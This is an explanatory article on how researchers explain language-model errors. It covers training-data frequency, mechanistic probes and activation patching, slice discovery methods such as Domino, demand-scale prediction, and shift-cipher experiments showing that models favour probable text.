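# Explaining Machine-Learning Errors from Training Data and Observable Quantities

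## What it means to explain a model's error

A data-based explanation of a machine-learning error cites properties of the training data or the training signal, such as how often a fact occurs in the training text. It draws on observable quantities, which researchers can measure without examining the model's internal computation. These include the length of an input, the frequency of a word, a count in the training text, and the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. A mechanistic explanation cites the computation by which the trained model produces the wrong answer. The two kinds of explanation are often compatible, and understanding why requires some background on how a model is trained.

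### How training makes a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input as a list of numbers, passes it through layers that do simple arithmetic, and outputs a set of probabilities. To train a network that sorts photographs, engineers start with random weights, feed in a labeled photograph, and compute how to change each weight to make the correct label slightly more probable. They make those changes and repeat the process with the next photograph, millions of times, without writing a rule for telling a cat from a dog.

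Language models learn in much the same way, except that the text supplies its own labels. As McCoy, Yao and colleagues explain in *Embers of autoregression* (2024), the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "I wrote a", a good model gives "letter" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights so that this word would get a higher probability if the model saw the passage again. This is called next-word prediction, although the units are strictly tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. To write, a trained model draws a word from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers call the resulting model a base model, and they then train it further to follow instructions and, in many recent systems,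 to write out its reasoning before it answers.

A model's weights stay fixed once training has stopped. Its internal activity, the intermediate numbers that the layers compute for a particular input, changes with every word of that input. So when a model gets a riddle right and a near copy of it wrong, the difference comes through the internal activity, apart from any randomness in sampling.

McCoy and colleagues sort the influences on a model into its training task, its training examples and its architecture, which is the design engineers fix before training. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let the computation at each word draw on the words before it. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about riddles or arithmetic. Two copies trained separately, one on chess games and the other on recipes, would share an architecture but compute quite different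 things.

We know more about a model's architecture than about the computation it learns, although people tend to group both as "what is inside". An engineer can read the architecture from the code. But training sets billions of parameters automatically, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to say what any single parameter is for or what procedure produces a decision.

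### The altered surgeon riddle

In a well-known puzzle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. For a 2025 study of medical reasoning, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai changed the puzzle to state outright that the boy's father is the surgeon. Some of the commercial models they tested still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

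Ethan Mollick's *On Jagged AGI* (2025) gives a shorter variant, in which a surgeon sees an injured boy and says, "I can operate on this boy!" OpenAI's reasoning model o3 again answered "mother". The Mount Sinai wording gives a clearer error to explain because it rules out the mother, while Mollick's only gives no reason to mention her.

Newer models may well get this riddle right, but the type of error has persisted. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 30 popular riddles and 30 near copies with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the copy he leaves on Monday, and ordinary counting is enough. With extended reasoning switched off, the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered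 ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they supplied a trick where none was needed.

The data-based explanation for the answer "mother" is that the internet holds many copies of the surgeon riddle and few variants, so next-word prediction rewards "mother" after almost anything that reads like the riddle's opening. The mechanistic explanation is that the network memorised the response during training, and the altered text is similar enough to the original to trigger that response, which overrides whatever reasoning the network could otherwise have applied.

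The error might come from the model's architecture. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so unless it writes out intermediate steps, it has limited computation to detect that one phrase has changed. Attention also combines information from the whole passage, where most of the words match the famous version. Testing this conjecture would require training networks of different designs on the same text and comparing their errors.

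A forum post about the riddle combines the data-based and mechanistic answers. According to the post, the training data contains many copies of the riddle and few variants, so the network learns circuitry for the memorised answer. This circuitry applies too widely because the data lacks counterexamples, and it survives the later stages of training and overrides the model's better abilities. The post recommends base-model behaviour of this sort as one of the first things to suspect when a capable model makes a silly mistake. This account is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because its author did not count riddles in any training set, retrain a model or look inside a network.

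### How several answers can be true at once

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system requires analysing it at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level concerns how a physical medium or software carries out the procedure. When a pocket calculator shows 12 after 7 + 5, we can explain the result by saying that it adds, that it carries a digit from one column to the next, or that its transistors switch, and all three explanations are valid.

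*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to language models at three levels: the function that shapes them, the solutions they seem to find, and how weights and units realise those solutions. The data-based answer to the riddle belongs mostly at the computational level. The model is trained to predict internet text, and "mother" is a good answer for that task, although it is the wrong answer to the user's question. (McCoy and colleagues call this reasoning from the problem to the behaviour the teleological approach.) The claim about a memorised response belongs one level lower.

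Architecture has no obvious place in this until one asks which system the levels describe. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that some earlier work applied Marr's levels to the learning process, with the architecture as part of the implementation, while more recent methods make it possible to study the representations and algorithms of the trained model itself. Laid side by side for the riddle, the two uses look like this:

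| Level | The learning process | The trained network on the altered riddle |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Predict the next word of internet text | Continue a text that resembles a famous riddle |
| Algorithmic | The rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of examples | Recall a stored answer, or work one out from the wording |
| Implementation | The architecture and other design settings | The particular weights and units that carry out the recall |

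The columns also mark a difference in time. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, distinguish why a model did X on input Y from why it developed that behaviour. They regard explanations of a single output as useful but limited, because these concern one finished set of weights, whereas an account of the training process applies to every model that the process produces. They measure progress by whether researchers can predict, intervene in and eventually design training. Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same error. Ranking the training account higher suits someone who is about to train a model, but someone who has to repair a model already in use may care more about what it computes now.

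The answers are compatible, but any of them could still be wrong, so each needs its own evidence. The riddle could appear ten thousand times in a network's training data, and the network could still fail on the altered version for some other reason.

### Why this wrong answer and not the right one?

The question "Why did the model answer 'mother'?" is incomplete because the explanation depends on the alternative one has in mind. The model answered "mother" rather than gibberish because it learned English. If the alternative is "father", the copies of the riddle in the training data become relevant. The architecture by itself cannot explain why the model answered "mother" rather than "father", since the same architecture produces the right answer to other questions about fathers. It is relevant to why this network goes wrong where a network of another design, trained on the same text, would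 not.

A contrast of this kind can be measured. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) takes a question about a person who wants a clean car and lives 100 metres from the car wash: should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. The score is the difference between two log-probabilities,

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE),

so that a positive value means that the model gives the wrong answer the higher probability. Six of seven models had positive scores on all six phrasings of the question, with averages from 2.2 to 13.8, which is to say that "walk" was between about nine and about a million times as probable as "drive". Across three such scenarios these six models got 9 of 108 prompts right. (The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18.)

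Editing the input to hide, neutralise or contradict the distance moved every model toward "drive". Edits to the stated goal, which is what makes driving necessary, had smaller effects in no consistent direction. The wrong answer was therefore due in large part to the short distance. For the surgeon riddle, the corresponding score would be log p(mother) − log p(father), and the informative edits would make the text less like the famous version without changing the facts.

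### From correlation to cause

Evidence for data-based explanations often begins as a correlation. To test memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it had higher odds of answering that riddle correctly (odds ratio 1.43) and lower odds of answering the altered version correctly (0.76). We would expect this pattern if the model answered both versions from memory.

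This comparison is still observational. A riddle may be widely copied because its trick is unusually compelling, and a compelling trick may be harder to set aside whether or not the network has memorized the text. Another possible explanation for the error on the surgeon riddle is that later training rewarded answers that avoid assuming surgeons are men. That would also be an explanation from training data, but counting copies of the riddle would not distinguish it from memorization.

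Researchers get closer to the cause of an error when they change one thing and hold the rest constant. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes how such tests can distinguish reasoning from recitation. If a model reasons, its answer should change when a small edit alters the question's meaning, but not when the question is paraphrased. A model that recites a memorized answer should give the same answer after the edit, and may fail on the paraphrase.

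*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses both sorts of change. In one famous puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. If there are 15 purple and 15 yellow instead, it is easy to see that they can, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. A third version keeps this easy logic but replaces the chameleons with fans of rival football clubs.

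On 64 problems of this kind, GPT-4o solved 33% of the easy versions when they resembled the famous puzzle and 52% when they did not. The corresponding scores were 50% and 59% for o1, and 75% and 80% for o3. All nine models did better on the reworded problems. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a related pattern with 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but scored well below people on the altered versions.

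Since the logic stayed the same, the result is good evidence that resemblance to a famous text causes errors in these trained models. But Malek and colleagues had language models draft the reworded problems before checking them by hand, and the drafts may have been clearer in other ways. The experiment also varies only the input, not the training data. Showing that copies in the training text produced the error would require training otherwise identical models with and without those copies, which outsiders cannot do with commercial systems.

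One objection is that the models are behaving sensibly, because if nearly every text in riddle form has a trick answer, expecting a trick is sound statistics. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, under either description, the models fail to check whether the content calls for a trick. Their reply seems right about the behaviour, but the objection still provides a good data-based explanation of where the behaviour came from.

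### Looking inside the network

Testing the mechanistic answer requires access to the model's internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that represents a recognisable concept. If the point moves in a particular direction whenever the text mentions hospitals, that direction may be a hospital feature.

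A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a layer's activity. For example, a probe might learn from many versions of the riddle to tell whether the text identifies the surgeon as the father. If it succeeded on a version where the model answers "mother", the information would have reached that layer, but later layers might not use it.

Ablation replaces the output of a network component with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, to see what changes. If "mother" is no longer the model's top prediction once a component is ablated, that component was contributing to the error.

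A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers propose as the part carrying out a given behaviour. Support for a circuit comes from ablation and from activation patching, in which researchers record activity on one input and insert it while the network processes another. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) inserts activity from an example with a different correct answer and measures how far performance falls, which picks out the components that the behaviour needs. *Reason to Rote* (2025) measures how much of the correct behaviour a patch restores:

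(ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt)

Here ℓ is the average raw score of the correct answer, before conversion to a probability. It is measured in the patched run, in a run on a corrupted input and in a run on the clean input. A value of 1 means that the patch restored the correct answer's score to its level on the clean input, and 0 means that the patch had no effect.

The same work includes a small analogue of the riddle. Its networks learned addition from examples that included wrong answers, and on some problems they gave a memorised answer instead of computing one. When the researchers supplied the first part of the correct sum, the networks went back to computing. So a network can contain both a stored response and a working procedure, and the stored response can override the procedure at the first step. The mechanistic answer to the riddle assumes the same, although addition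 learned from noisy examples is very different from a commercial chatbot's response to a riddle about a surgeon.

Patching experiments also suggest caution in interpreting errors measured with reasoning switched off. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) recorded the output of attention components while a model worked step by step and inserted it into runs in which the model answered directly. This moved the direct runs toward the step-by-step behaviour. Writing out the reasoning therefore changes the computation behind the final answer, so a mechanism that explains an error in a direct answer may be absent, or outweighed by others, when the model writes out its reasoning.

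A mechanism found in one network does not necessarily hold in another. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine a single model. Where researchers have compared training checkpoints and model sizes, the broad mechanisms tended to persist, but the individual neurons involved changed considerably. An explanation of the riddle error that names particular neurons might therefore be true of only one model.

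## Finding the kinds of input on which a model fails

Fascendini and colleagues wrote their altered riddles because they already suspected that models would get such riddles wrong. Developers more often start with a model, a large test set and a list of wrong answers, and don't know what the wrong answers have in common. Error analysis is a procedure for identifying those shared features.

Developers first run the model on inputs whose correct answers they know, and collect the errors. They then describe every input by properties they can measure, such as its length, its topic, its rarest word or the hospital that supplied a scan. They include the inputs the model got right because they need them for comparison. If 40% of the inputs it got wrong contain a negated sentence, but so do 40% of those it got right, negation is not associated with errors. Next, developers look for slices, which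 are groups of inputs that share a describable property, with an unusually high error rate. Finally, they check each suspicious slice on fresh data.

Suppose a model makes 500 errors on 10,000 inputs, an error rate of 5%. Of these inputs, 200 contain a date in an unusual format, and the model gets 60 of them wrong, or 30%. This slice holds 2% of the inputs but 12% of the errors. If the date format were unrelated to the errors, we would expect about 10 errors in the slice, give or take 3, so 60 is far too many to attribute to chance.

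The other 9,800 inputs contain 440 errors, a rate of about 4.5%. If developers brought the date slice down to that rate, they would remove 51 errors and lower the overall rate from 5% to about 4.5%. Explaining every date failure would still leave 88% of the errors unexplained. A slice can therefore have a high error rate and still account for few of a model's errors.

### Slices that look bad by luck

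That calculation assumed that the developers had dates in mind from the start. If they searched 1,000 slices and reported the worst ones, luck would be a much better explanation. Suppose a model's errors have no pattern, so that every input has a 5% chance of failing. A slice of 200 inputs then has about a 4.4% chance of containing 16 or more errors, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance, which allows a 5% risk of a false alarm. Across 1,000 slices of this size, we should expect about 44 such false discoveries, including two or three with at least 20 errors, double the average rate. Smaller slices produce more extreme error rates by chance. With 20 inputs in each, about 16 slices in 1,000 would have an error rate of 20% or higher.

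One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated risk by the number of slices, here giving 1 in 20,000 for each. A slice of 200 then needs 25 errors to be flagged, instead of 16. The date slice easily exceeds that, but a slice with a true error rate of 10%, twice the average, would usually go unnoticed.

The other remedy is to test the slice on inputs that the developers did not use in the search. A slice with a true error rate of 30% should again show about 60 errors in 200 new inputs, while a lucky slice should show only about 10. But if the developers retest all 44 lucky slices at the original threshold, about two will pass again. A real slice will also tend to show a lower error rate on the second test if they picked it for being the worst, because they are more likely to pick a slice where chance added to the errors. To judge a reported slice, a reader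 needs to know how many others the developers tried, including those they dropped.

### Discovering slices that nobody has labelled

A program can find every date in a text, but photographs and scans rarely come with labels for everything they show. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. These models relied on the chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, and they often made errors on patients without one. Nobody can compute the error rate for X-rays without a drain unless someone has recorded which X-rays show one.

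Domino was an early algorithm for automatically finding and naming such slices. Suppose engineers train a bird detector on photographs in which birds mostly appear against the sky, and it now falsely detects birds in empty skies. Domino searches for this pattern in three steps.

1. **Embedding.** A separate network converts each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. For photographs Domino uses CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and can also embed phrases in the same space. A picture of the sky therefore lies close to the words "blue sky".

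2. **Clustering.** Grouping the photographs by content alone would put skies with birds and empty skies together. Domino groups them by content, correct label and prediction at once. It assumes that every photograph belongs to one of several hidden slices, each with its own typical content, labels and predictions, and it searches for the slices that make the data most probable:

   Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

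Here zᵢ is the embedding of photograph i, yᵢ is its correct label, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and Sⱼ is slice j. The algorithm estimates how likely each photograph is to belong to each slice, recomputes what is typical of each slice, and repeats. γ sets the weight of the labels and predictions. When γ is zero, Domino clusters photographs by content only, and when it is very high, Domino sorts them by type of error, mostly ignoring what they show. With a suitable γ, one slice should contain the empty skies that the network called birds.

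3. **Description.** Domino averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. This removes whatever all the "no bird" photographs share and leaves what is distinctive about this group. The algorithm then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the best match, which here should be something like "sky".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which they already knew the slice. The cases used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, some with trained models and some with simulated predictions. Each slice had one of three defects: it was rare in the training data, it broke a correlation between the label and something else, or many of its training labels were wrong. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked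 the correct name for the slice first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the defect.

So Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices. The 36% is also a poor measure of false discoveries, because the scoring compares each true slice with the closest match among those an algorithm returns and does not penalize spurious extras. Domino's users would still have to check every proposed slice on new data.

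When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced the CLIP embeddings with the photograph classifier's own internal activity, the share of correct examples among the top ten in a slice fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for slices that involved a correlation. This makes sense because a network that uses the sky to detect birds has to represent the sky somewhere, but it need not represent a rare subtype that it never learned to distinguish. For such subtypes, a description of the image from a separate model may be more informative.

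### Rating every question on the same scales

Domino groups the inputs first and then looks for a name for each group. Language models have since made it practical to fix a list of properties first, because they can rate every input on each property. A short list fixed in advance also makes it less likely that a property will seem related to the errors only by chance.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate questions on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds, and five concern branches of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before in places such as textbooks or websites, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. A question about where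 Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question with ten easy additions demands no more quantitative reasoning than a question with one, but it has a higher volume. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. Its agreement with the consensus of five human raters averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The atypicality rating, however, is GPT-4o's guess about what exists in published text, made without searching any training data.

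The researchers use these ratings to calculate a model's ability on each scale. They take the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Across 15 models, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while models that write out their reasoning did better on logic, quantities and picking out relevant information.

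To predict individual errors, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions it averages, on the 19 numbers for each question. They measured its success by AUROC. Take at random one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong: AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, they also trained a forest on standard word embeddings and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the text of the questions. These are the averages over the 15 models, weighted by each model's accuracy:

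| Questions used for testing | Demand scales | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, a random forest trained on the 19 ratings does no better than a fine-tuned network that reads the whole question, though the forest trains in seconds and the fine-tuning took 300 hours. The forest does better on unfamiliar material, which is good evidence that the scales capture something general about what makes a question hard, not just quirks of particular benchmarks. Its predictions were still noticeably worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this drop to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models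 to fail.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in *Nature*, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure needs some caution because the closest match in the 2025 paper is an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.852. An accuracy percentage would also need a baseline, since o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly and always predicting success for it would therefore be 84% accurate.

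### Warning signs in the wording of a question

A cheaper way to anticipate errors uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its own input. A language model computes these as it reads, so nobody has to rate the question or wait for an answer. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, test whether they reveal which figures of speech a model will misunderstand. (Other researchers predict errors with probes of a network's internal activity.)

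Two of their measures are standard in information theory. The surprisal of a token tᵢ is high when the model did not expect it after the preceding text:

surprisal(tᵢ) = −log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before it reached the token, by averaging surprisal over every token w in its vocabulary:

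H(tᵢ) = −Σ_w P(w | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) log₂ P(w | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

After "caught between a rock and a hard", a good model should assign a high probability to "place", so both values should be low. The third measure adds a penalty to surprisal when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The fourth measures how much each token changes the log-probability of the next.

Mi and colleagues gave seven models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, questions from five benchmarks, such as whether a phrase was literal or figurative. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict wrong answers from the four measures, using each measure's average or maximum over the sentence. A second version also used measurements taken on and around the phrase. For the sentence "Suddenly she was caught between a rock and a hard place", the method estimated an 81% risk of error, and the model wrongly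 called the phrase literal.

They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that were wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that the method flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model fails. Flagging every answer as an error gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate e, so the F1 is 2e/(1 + e). On ConMeC, a benchmark about nouns used to mean something related, such as "glass" for wine, Llama-3.2-1B answered only 2.2% of questions correctly. The method's F1 there was 98.9, the same as flagging every answer would score.

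The table shows the same comparison for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. The values for flagging every answer can be calculated from the model's accuracy, and the last two columns show the published scores for a small neural network trained on the measures.

| Benchmark | Subject | Model's accuracy | F1 if every answer is flagged | F1, whole sentence | F1, with phrase measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
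| DICE | Idioms | 83.7% | 28.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |
| MOH-X | Metaphorical verbs | 86.1% | 24.4 | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| TroFi | Metaphorical verbs | 66.9% | 49.7 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
| PUB 14 | Names standing for something related | 21.4% | 88.0 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| ConMeC | Nouns standing for something related | 62.3% | 54.8 | 33.5 | 40.4 |

Mi and colleagues conclude that their measures give a reliable signal of error because they often beat simpler ones, such as the average log-probability of the sentence. But many of those simpler predictors had an F1 score of 0 on the larger models, meaning they caught no errors, so they are easy to beat. A method that flags only a few answers could be useful despite a low F1 if it is usually right about them, but F1 alone can't show whether it is.

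The strongest evidence for the method comes from Llama-3.2-3B on idioms, where the method scored 78.0 and flagging everything would have scored 61.0. The probabilities clearly carried information about the errors there, but the average log-probability alone scored 76.2, so the finer measurements added little.

### From where a model fails to why

The main objection to all these methods is that they identify slices where a model fails but don't explain why it fails there. Domino's test cases illustrate the problem. Suppose that a network often misses collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains. Such patients may be rare in the training data, the network may have learned to rely on drains, or doctors may have mislabelled many of these scans. These causes can produce the same slice but need different repairs: more scans of such patients, training data in which drains no longer predict the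 diagnosis, or corrected labels. Error rates on a test set can't distinguish between the causes. Someone has to examine the training data and, ideally, change the suspected cause and retrain the model.

A subtler version of the objection applies to demand scales. Zhou and colleagues say their method can explain failures causally. On their account, when a question requires level 4 of an ability and the model has level 2, the model fails because that ability is insufficient. But the ability score summarizes the model's earlier successes and failures, so saying that a low score caused a new failure is close to saying that the model fails on the kind of question it fails on. The explanation is more than a restatement, because it predicts results on new tasks, but it doesn't show where the weakness came from.

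An experiment can establish that a property of the input causes the errors rather than merely accompanying them. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) did this for a task that language models are surprisingly bad at. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of numbers in which some rows had a category label, and asked it to label the remaining rows without tools. Standard statistical methods, some of them decades old, did much better.

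They first had to rule out that Claude was answering from memory. For each dataset, they hid every row of one category, so that nothing in the prompt could reveal its label. Claude still recovered the hidden labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on irises and breast cancer, so it must have known them from training. They excluded such datasets because remembered answers would have hidden the failure.

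They then tested five possible causes one at a time. Moving the categories further apart helped Claude less than it helped the other methods. Rounding the numbers made no difference, and neither did asking for fewer labels at once. Claude could also read columns in the text format. When the researchers put the answers in one column of the table, it found and copied them almost without fail, even among 60 other columns.

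The number of columns did affect Claude's accuracy. The researchers replaced the columns of each dataset with varying numbers of random mixtures of them. As the number grew, Claude's accuracy fell, while the eight other methods held steady or improved. At about 16 columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common category. In the most controlled version, the researchers expanded two columns of artificial data into as many as 64 mixtures. This left the information in the data unchanged, but Claude's accuracy still dropped sharply.

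This ties the failure to an observable quantity far more firmly than error rates alone could. That quantity could still be prompt length rather than table width, because wider tables make longer prompts. The copying test doesn't fully rule out length, since copying one column from a long prompt is easier than combining many. The experiments on width also used only one model.

Garnelo and Czarnecki call their account behavioural, not mechanistic. On tables with two columns, Claude's answers agreed up to 91.6% of the time with those of methods that label a point according to its neighbours. On the wider real datasets, none of 252 versions of standard methods agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions, so what Claude does there is unknown. The account also doesn't yet explain the errors from training data, since it refers only to a property of the input. Text that teaches a model to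 combine dozens of numerical columns may be scarce, or transformers may be poorly suited to the task. Varying the width of the table can't distinguish between these explanations, but training the same architecture on more tables with many numerical columns could.

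## Errors that follow how common a task or answer is in the training text

Garnelo and Czarnecki could not tell whether Claude failed on wide tables because suitable training text is scarce. One way to investigate this is to compare two tasks that take the same steps but differ in how often people write about them, or two answers that differ only in how likely people are to write them. If a model does much better on the more common task or answer, its training text is a plausible reason for the gap.

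McCoy and colleagues designed comparisons of this kind using a teleological, or goal-based, approach. They ask what problem developers trained a system to solve, then predict which errors should result from solving it. Biologists often reason this way. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the same research, gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden seeds. Someone who knew how the two birds feed could have predicted this difference without examining their brains.

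McCoy and colleagues predict three effects of training language models mostly on next-word prediction, or autoregression. A model should do better at a task that is common in the training text than at an equally simple task that is rare there. It should also do better when the correct answer is probable text. Probable text in the question should sometimes help too, though less. These effects should appear even when a task has exactly one right answer and a simple procedure for finding it, such as reversing a list of words.

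Each prediction is that one thing will be harder than another, not that it will be impossible. An ordinary benchmark could easily miss the effect of improbable answers, because test writers tend to use natural sentences, and improbable sentences are by definition rare among those.

### Why a probable wrong answer can beat the right one

Suppose a model has to decode a message whose correct translation is "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." With "changed" in place of "chanted", the sentence would be much more probable. The model's task is to find the output with the highest probability given the input, and Bayes' rule breaks that probability into parts:

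P(output | input) = P(input | output) · P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

P(rare | input) / P(common | input) = [P(input | rare) / P(input | common)] × [P(rare) / P(common)]

The first factor on the right is the evidence, meaning how strongly the coded message favours the rare sentence over the common one. The second is the ratio of the two sentences' prior probabilities, meaning how probable each is as English before anyone looks at the message.

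Only one sentence produces this coded message, so for a perfect decoder the evidence would be infinitely strong and the prior probabilities would not matter. But a trained model has learned only an approximation of the code, so it gives some probability to sentences that nearly fit. Suppose the evidence favours the correct sentence by 100 to 1, but a wrong sentence is 1,000 times more probable beforehand. The odds for the correct sentence are then 100 × 1/1,000 = 1/10, so the model gives the wrong sentence 10 times the probability of the correct one.

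Now suppose a better model has learned the code more precisely, so that the evidence favours the correct sentence by 10,000 to 1. The prior probabilities are the same, but the correct sentence is now 10 times as probable as its rival. This suggests why the effect should shrink as models improve. It need not disappear, because the same model would still get a sentence wrong if the rival's prior probability were a million times higher.

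The other two predictions concern the quality of the evidence. A model trained on few examples of a task will approximate it poorly, so the prior probabilities will have more influence. The probability of the input should matter only when the model must have seen that particular input in training. Birthdays are an extreme case, since nobody can work out a birthday from a name. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the public figures who appear most often in web text and 23% of those who appear least often.

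In the preprint, McCoy and colleagues give a derivation at Marr's computational level, which describes how a system that solves this problem imperfectly should behave, whatever happens inside it. They do not claim that a network computes these two factors separately. They also acknowledge that the effects could have sources other than next-word prediction. Any system that models text would favour probable text, and any system that learns from statistics would do better on common tasks. So even a clear frequency effect would be evidence of statistical learning from text, not specifically of next-word prediction.

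### Shift ciphers and other tests

McCoy and colleagues gave 11 tasks to five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are out of date, but the experimental design is still instructive.

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". This version, rot-13, is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers.

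To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled everything except the first and last words: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Decoding each version takes the same letter-by-letter steps. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the natural sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. It showed the same pattern on other tasks:

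| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy, most probable answers | Accuracy, least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form an acronym from first letters | 76% | 67% |

Across the five models and these five tasks, the effect was statistically significant in all but two cases. Gemini decoded none of the ciphers, so its accuracy could not fall, and Claude 3 showed no clear effect on acronyms.

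A more specific test used natural sentences with one word changed, like the one about names being chanted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable original sentence more often than the correct answer. In one case, GPT-4 changed a need to collaborate with "otters" into a need to collaborate with "others". This is better evidence for the Bayesian account than a drop in accuracy, because many theories predict that odd sentences will cause errors, but the Bayesian account also predicts which error will occur.

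Of the 25 possible shifts, 1, 3 and 13 are mentioned most often in C4, a public collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and 13 is the convention on online forums. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including a shift of 2. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general procedure, but its accuracy was still highest at 13.

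When GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers with rare shifts, its wrong answers were often famous quotations. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities encoded with a shift of 10, it answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. We would expect this if the model had learned so little about the task that the coded message hardly affected its answer, which instead depended mostly on the prior probability of each possible output.

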